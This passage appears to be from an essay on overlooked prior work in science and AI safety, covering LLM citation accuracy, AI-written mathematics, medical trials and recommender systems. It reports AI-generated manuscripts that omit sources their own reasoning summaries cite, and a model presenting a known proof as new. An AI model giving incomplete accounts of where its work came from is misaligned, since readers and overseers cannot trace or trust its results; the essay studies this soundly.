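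Web search helps only partly. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the publication details of 931 named papers. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Search engines had probably not indexed some of the newest papers, but Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory. Their test also gave the model the title, which someone looking for a forgotten result does not have.

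### What researchers cite after adopting them

In these experiments, no person chose among the models' suggestions. Kusumegi and colleagues studied what researchers cite after they begin to write with language models, and found a different pattern. They searched preprints from three servers up to June 2024 for abstracts whose wording resembled a model's, and dated each researcher's adoption to the first such abstract. Compared with non-users, adopters went on to cite works 0.379 years (about four and a half months) younger. They were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were no more famous than before.

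Records of visits to arXiv show a similar pattern. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who arrived from Bing opened newer and less-cited documents than people who arrived from Google. They also opened books 26.3% more often.

These results need not conflict with those of Liu and Algaba. A model working from memory suggests famous papers, while a person using an AI search tool can pick something newer and more obscure from a list of results. The growth in book citations might help old ideas, since textbooks preserve many of them, but a cited book can also be recent and from the citing author's own field.

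In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) found a flaw in how the study dates adoption. A researcher who posts five papers in a month has five chances of triggering the detector, so the month of "adoption" tends to be busier than the months before it. Output then seems to rise after adoption even if nothing has changed. When Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.36 with the detector.

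Their criticism concerns the number of papers researchers write. The citation estimates rely on the same adoption dates and so need the same test, although there is no obvious reason the flaw would make references newer. The Bing comparison avoids the problem because it does not use the detector.

### Missing sources in AI-generated mathematics

AI systems now also write papers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 families on prominent problems and compared the main ideas in each proof with earlier work. For ten of the 38, Xie lists closely related earlier work that the manuscript does not cite.

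The related work ranges from decades old to very recent. One manuscript proves that fractions approximate π no better than they approximate almost any other number, using a method with forerunners from 1981 and 2014. The proof that matrix multiplication takes at most about n^2.25 steps follows a template that Alman and Li published in 2026. For a problem about operator algebras, the closest related work came out in the same month as the manuscript, which suggests simultaneous discovery.

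When a paper by human authors lacks a reference, readers can rarely tell whether they knew the source. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for a few families, and these sometimes show whether the model knew a source it didn't cite. One manuscript, on the relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe fast charged particles and the fields they produce, uses an idea close to one in a 2025 paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The reasoning summary cites their paper six times, but the manuscript never does. A second manuscript, on a formula from the physics of disordered magnets, omits two earlier sources that its reasoning summary names.

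In these two cases, the source was available during the work but the reference was lost before the final paper, so they are omissions rather than rediscoveries. They are the easiest omissions to correct, because OpenAI could compare each reasoning record with the reference list before release. The missing references do not make the proofs less correct, but readers cannot trace where the ideas came from without them.

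Xie chose well-known problems, so ten in 38 can't be taken as the rate for the whole release. Xie used another AI system, Claude Fable 5.1, to make the comparisons and describes them as provisional. Some families did not get a fresh literature search, so there may be more omissions.

A smaller case from 2025 shows how such an omission can mislead a model's users. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 to solve a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it produced an elegant proof of half of the answer. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they started again and asked GPT-5 Pro what was known about the problem, rather than for a solution, it named Alon's paper.

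### Forgotten solutions that AI search found

Asked about the literature, models can find work that specialists have overlooked. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes several other problems on the Erdős list, each with a different obstacle:

- Erdős and a co-author had posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite. Checking them all would have taken a person a very long time, but GPT-5 Pro found a solution on the first attempt from a screenshot of the problem.
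- Christian Pommerenke had solved problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems that even the published review of the paper missed. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.
- For problem 750, a 1982 paper proved a slightly different statement. GPT-5 found the paper and supplied the short step that turned it into a partial answer.

These cases are better evidence than citation averages that differences in vocabulary and the volume of papers make useful results hard to find, because the searches found such results. They also show that a language model can find them despite both problems.

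AI systems that try to solve open problems often repeat old work too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports counts from a community record of AI work on the Erdős problems. Among the contributions made with little human help, about 60 have no known comparable literature, and about 25 had comparable literature that was found only afterwards. Nearly 30% of the results that at first looked new therefore had a precedent, though not always an identical one.

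The true share could be higher, since no search can prove that an earlier solution does not exist. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions behind AI results searched for one to this problem and found none. Mathematicians including Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao now post failed AI searches as evidence that a problem is really open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI systems, had to remove one after its compilers discovered that the answer was already in print.

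Safety researchers would find such searches harder to use than mathematicians do, because a mathematician can paste in an exact statement and check whether an old theorem answers it. The question of how to stop a robot from causing side effects has no exact statement, and Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper answers only part of it. Researchers also have to suspect that earlier work exists before they search for it, and the deep learning researchers of 2013 had little reason to think of spam filters. Conferences could avoid this problem by searching the literature for every submission. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewing tools might assess novelty, but are unsure whether these tools would help editors and reviewers or create new problems.

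## What is lost when older results go unread

Searching the literature for every submission would take time and money. Whether the search would be worthwhile depends on what researchers lose when they overlook an older result. There are at least six kinds of loss, and some have little to do with safety.

| What researchers lose | Example | What the loss affects |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions under which a result holds | The theorem that free information never hurts fails for some kinds of agent | Safety, if people rely on a guarantee that does not apply |
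| Negative results | By 2019, NLP researchers knew that probes could do well on random representations | Safety, if people trust a method that others have found misleading |
| Strong baselines | Simple probes often did as well as sparse autoencoders, and a small translation metric beat much larger models on some tests | Safety, if the weaker method is a safeguard |
| A shared vocabulary | "Evasion" and "adversarial examples" | Safety indirectly, because searches miss useful work |
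| Time | At least four authors worked out the same basic result about programs that read each other's code | Safety only through delay |
| Credit | Papers on reward models cite Bradley and Terry but not Zermelo | Mainly fairness to authors |

Losses of the first three kinds are the most dangerous because they can give people false confidence. Suppose a developer adopts a new monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests, unaware that an older and simpler one would catch 95%. Twice as many harmful requests get through as would with the older monitor, and the developer can't tell this from its own tests.

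The case studies involving these kinds of loss also gave the most support to premise 5, that knowing the older work would have changed the later work. They include the cases of control tasks, threat models and Aumann's work on incomplete preferences.

Missing credit is mostly unfair to authors, but a missing reference also makes readers less likely to find details that later summaries leave out. Hook followed the citations of a physics paper from 2000 about a composite material with unusual electromagnetic properties. The earliest papers to cite it described what the physicists had built and mentioned that others disputed the interpretation, but they left out the frequencies at which the material worked. Two papers from 2005 credited it with a demonstration that researchers had reported separately in 2001. This is only one example, but safety results often depend on details of this kind.

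### Medical trials that overlook earlier trials

Nobody seems to have measured how much these losses have harmed AI safety. Medicine has better evidence because researchers often pool trials of the same treatment in a meta-analysis, and the list of pooled trials shows which earlier ones each trial could have cited.

In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) checked whether reports of 1,523 randomised trials cited trials of the same treatment published more than a year earlier. The trials had been published since 1963 and were drawn from 227 meta-analyses from 2004. The median report cited 21% of the earlier trials. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number cited was two, and it did not rise as more trials became available. The cited trials contained only about 24%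 of the earlier participants, so the trialists were not simply citing the largest trials.

These figures measure what researchers cited, not what they read. Robinson and Goodman could not find out why trials went uncited, and some of the uncited trials may have influenced the design of the new trial. A report could also score low because, instead of the individual trials, it cited a systematic review, which searches for and assesses all the evidence on a question.

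Reports of clinical trials now cite earlier systematic reviews much more often. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, examined 4,003 trials, each published at least two years after a relevant review. The share that cited any systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to 71.8% in 2020–21. They found no link between citation and journals' rules on citing reviews, perhaps because journals did not enforce the rules. But only 142 of the trials appeared in journals that explicitly required such citations, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

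### Aprotinin and hexamethonium

The drug aprotinin reduces bleeding during heart surgery. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues collected 64 randomised trials, published between 1987 and 2002, that compared it with a placebo or no active treatment. They recalculated the combined result after each new trial. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, the odds of needing a blood transfusion with aprotinin had settled at about a quarter of the odds without it. If half of patients would need blood without the drug, about 20% would need it with the drug.

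The 52 later trials hardly changed this answer, and patients in their control groups went without a treatment that earlier trials had shown to work. The median report cited 20% of the previous trials. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients, 28 times as many as the median trial.

But the early trials had settled only whether aprotinin reduced transfusions compared with no treatment. Surgeons also had two other drugs for the same purpose. *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery* reports a trial of all three, in which 6.0% of patients given aprotinin died within 30 days, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% of those given the other drugs. The investigators stopped the trial early because of the deaths, and the manufacturer withdrew aprotinin. The dispute continued. Europe and Canada had allowed the drug back by the time Hutton,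 Joseph and colleagues published *Risks of harms using antifibrinolytics in cardiac surgery* (2012), and *Putting the record straight on aprotinin as safe and effective* (2013) defended it.

The redundant trials also used patients and money that could have gone towards the more important comparison, although researchers who knew the earlier results might not have made that comparison.

The second case is the death of a healthy 24-year-old volunteer at Johns Hopkins University in June 2001. She had inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug, in an experiment on how healthy lungs resist asthma. Reports published between 1953 and 1962 had linked the drug to lung damage, but neither the investigator nor the ethics committee had found them. Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death* quotes a report that the investigator had relied on a few sources, including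 the PubMed database, which then went back only to 1966. OHRP (2001), the US office that oversees the protection of research volunteers, nevertheless told the university in a letter that the information was "readily available" through routine searches and recent textbooks. Both accounts could be right, because a review article from 1972, within the years PubMed covered, had also discussed the subject.

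This case does not prove that unread papers can kill, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The known lung damage was associated with longer-term use of the drug for high blood pressure, and neither of the two panels that reviewed the death thought the missing papers would have stopped the study. OHRP also found many other failures, including that the investigators had used a chemical labelled for laboratory use only and had not promptly reported that the first volunteer had coughed and been short of breath for eight days.

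The investigator had cited four earlier studies in which 20 people inhaled the drug without reported harm. In one of them, from 1978, at least one volunteer had fallen ill. The researchers did not think the drug was responsible and left the illness out of their paper, so no literature search could have found it.

Medicine is an imperfect guide to AI research. A medical meta-analysis identifies trials of the same treatment, but deciding whether two AI papers solve the same problem takes expert judgment. A 1950s report of lung damage still applies because human lungs have not changed, whereas a finding about the neural networks of the 1990s may not hold for today's. An unnecessary trial also puts patients at risk directly, while an unnecessary machine learning experiment usually wastes only computing time and salaries, and any harm comes later, when someone relies on a mistaken result. But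 duplication could be more common in AI research, which has few equivalents of medicine's systematic reviews and ethics committees.

### Recommender systems

Machine learning has its own measured example, though not from safety research. It comes from recommender systems, which predict which films, books or products a person will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) identified 18 recommenders based on neural networks that had appeared at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, but could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They tested these seven on the original data against simpler methods, each carefully tuned. One of the simpler methods finds the users most similar to a person and recommends what those users liked.

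Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural systems. One test hid an item that each user had chosen and checked whether a system's top five recommendations included it. A neural system called CMN succeeded 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded 54% of the time. The seventh neural system clearly beat these simple methods but did not consistently beat a linear model from 2011.

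*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, the extended study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), covered 26 papers, 12 of which were reproducible. Only one of the 12 systems clearly outperformed the older methods, and only on one dataset. Two of the best simple methods, from 2014 and 2017, seemed to be "almost unknown in the community".

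Poor reading explains only part of this. CMN's developers compared it with a nearest-neighbour method but did not report how they tuned that method. Other researchers compared their neural systems with earlier neural systems, which might never have beaten a well-tuned older method. Someone who had read all the older papers but tuned only the new system could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

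The problem has persisted. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested recommenders that try to infer why someone is using a service, for instance to compare products or to browse. Only 5 of 13 papers came with code that the researchers could run (38%, compared with 39% in the 2019 study). Each of the five systems performed worse than at least one traditional method. In one dataset, test data for 17,290 of 23,566 users had leaked into the training data.

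All three studies share some authors, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite similar findings by Rendle and colleagues on systems that predict users' ratings. Researchers in the field now check published results fairly often. The survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) cites such checks from the field's main conference in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### The case for forgetting

There is also a good case that researchers should forget most old work and rediscover what they need. Two imaginary fields help to test it. In the nameless field, a database holds every proved theorem, with its assumptions and proof, but no authors, dates or references. In the unread field, software adds a complete and accurate reference list to every paper, but nobody reads the works listed.

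Judged by citation age, a field that cites old papers without reading them would look more scholarly than one that keeps old theorems available without names or citations, because the second field would have no references to measure. Yet researchers in the second field could look up any theorem they needed, while those in the first would keep proving the same ones again. The first field would be better only at giving authors credit.

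People have more reason to trust a result if two groups reach it separately, especially from different assumptions, as economists and machine learning researchers did with the softmax rule. Repeated studies are also how doctors came to know that aprotinin reduced transfusions. Hook adds that a result many authors have restated has been tested more than an original nobody reads.

In the unread field, two groups could confirm each other's result without anyone noticing. If the nameless field's database also held experiments, and one result appeared in it ten times, readers could not tell whether ten groups had obtained the result or nine had copied the first. This matters less for theorems, since anyone can check a proof. For experiments, credit affects more than fairness, because readers need to know where each result came from to judge how much evidence there is.

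Presenting an old idea in new terms can make it usable. Deep learning researchers paid little attention to attacks on spam filters but eagerly took up adversarial examples. The name "Sleeping Beauties" brought new readers to Garfield's neglected article on delayed recognition. People who start from scratch may also choose better definitions, and they often understand a result more deeply after deriving it themselves.

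Reframing older ideas would be almost impossible in a field where nobody knew them, though it would be easy in one with no established names to defend. The value of reframing is therefore a good argument for letting people rename ideas, but a weak one for not reading older work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield studied contract theory in detail before reframing it for AI. Someone who wants to work out a problem alone can still search the literature before publishing.

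Forgetting is valuable because it spares readers obsolete work. In the nameless field, for example, most of the database would be useless to any one person. Wahle and colleagues would prefer researchers to decide consciously that an older work is irrelevant, rather than neglect it because they never engaged with it. But nobody can make that decision for millions of papers, so researchers have to rely on the selections in textbooks and reviews.

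Forgetting obsolete knowledge is risky because it can become relevant again. Doctors had stopped using hexamethonium by the 1970s, so they had little reason to remember its side effects, but those side effects mattered again when a volunteer took the drug.

Older theory often assumed systems unlike today's networks. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a description of every effect of its actions, and Kalman's results applied to linear systems. A researcher with limited time could reasonably guess that a theorem from the 1960s will not help with a language model, and would often be right. Researchers who knew the theorems but not who proved them could check this quickly, because every theorem comes with its assumptions. If they cited papers without reading them, they might cite a theorem that does not apply, and nobody would know.

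This objection is weaker for baselines and testing methods. Nearest-neighbour recommenders date from the 1990s and work nothing like neural networks, but they are still useful baselines because they perform the same task.

Searching for older results does not always save time. Suppose a literature search takes two days and rediscovering the result would take 20. The search saves time on average only if it has more than a 10% chance of finding the result. If a researcher could rebuild the result in an afternoon, the two-day search would not be worth doing. An AI tool that cut the search to one hour would lower the break-even chance to about 0.6%, assuming eight-hour workdays.

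This calculation works when only the researcher is harmed by missing something, but in safety research most of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose the two-day search also has a 1% chance of finding a warning that would prevent harm equivalent to losing 1,000 days of work. On average, the warning alone is worth 10 days, five times the length of the search. A researcher who counts only their own time would leave out this benefit and might skip the search.
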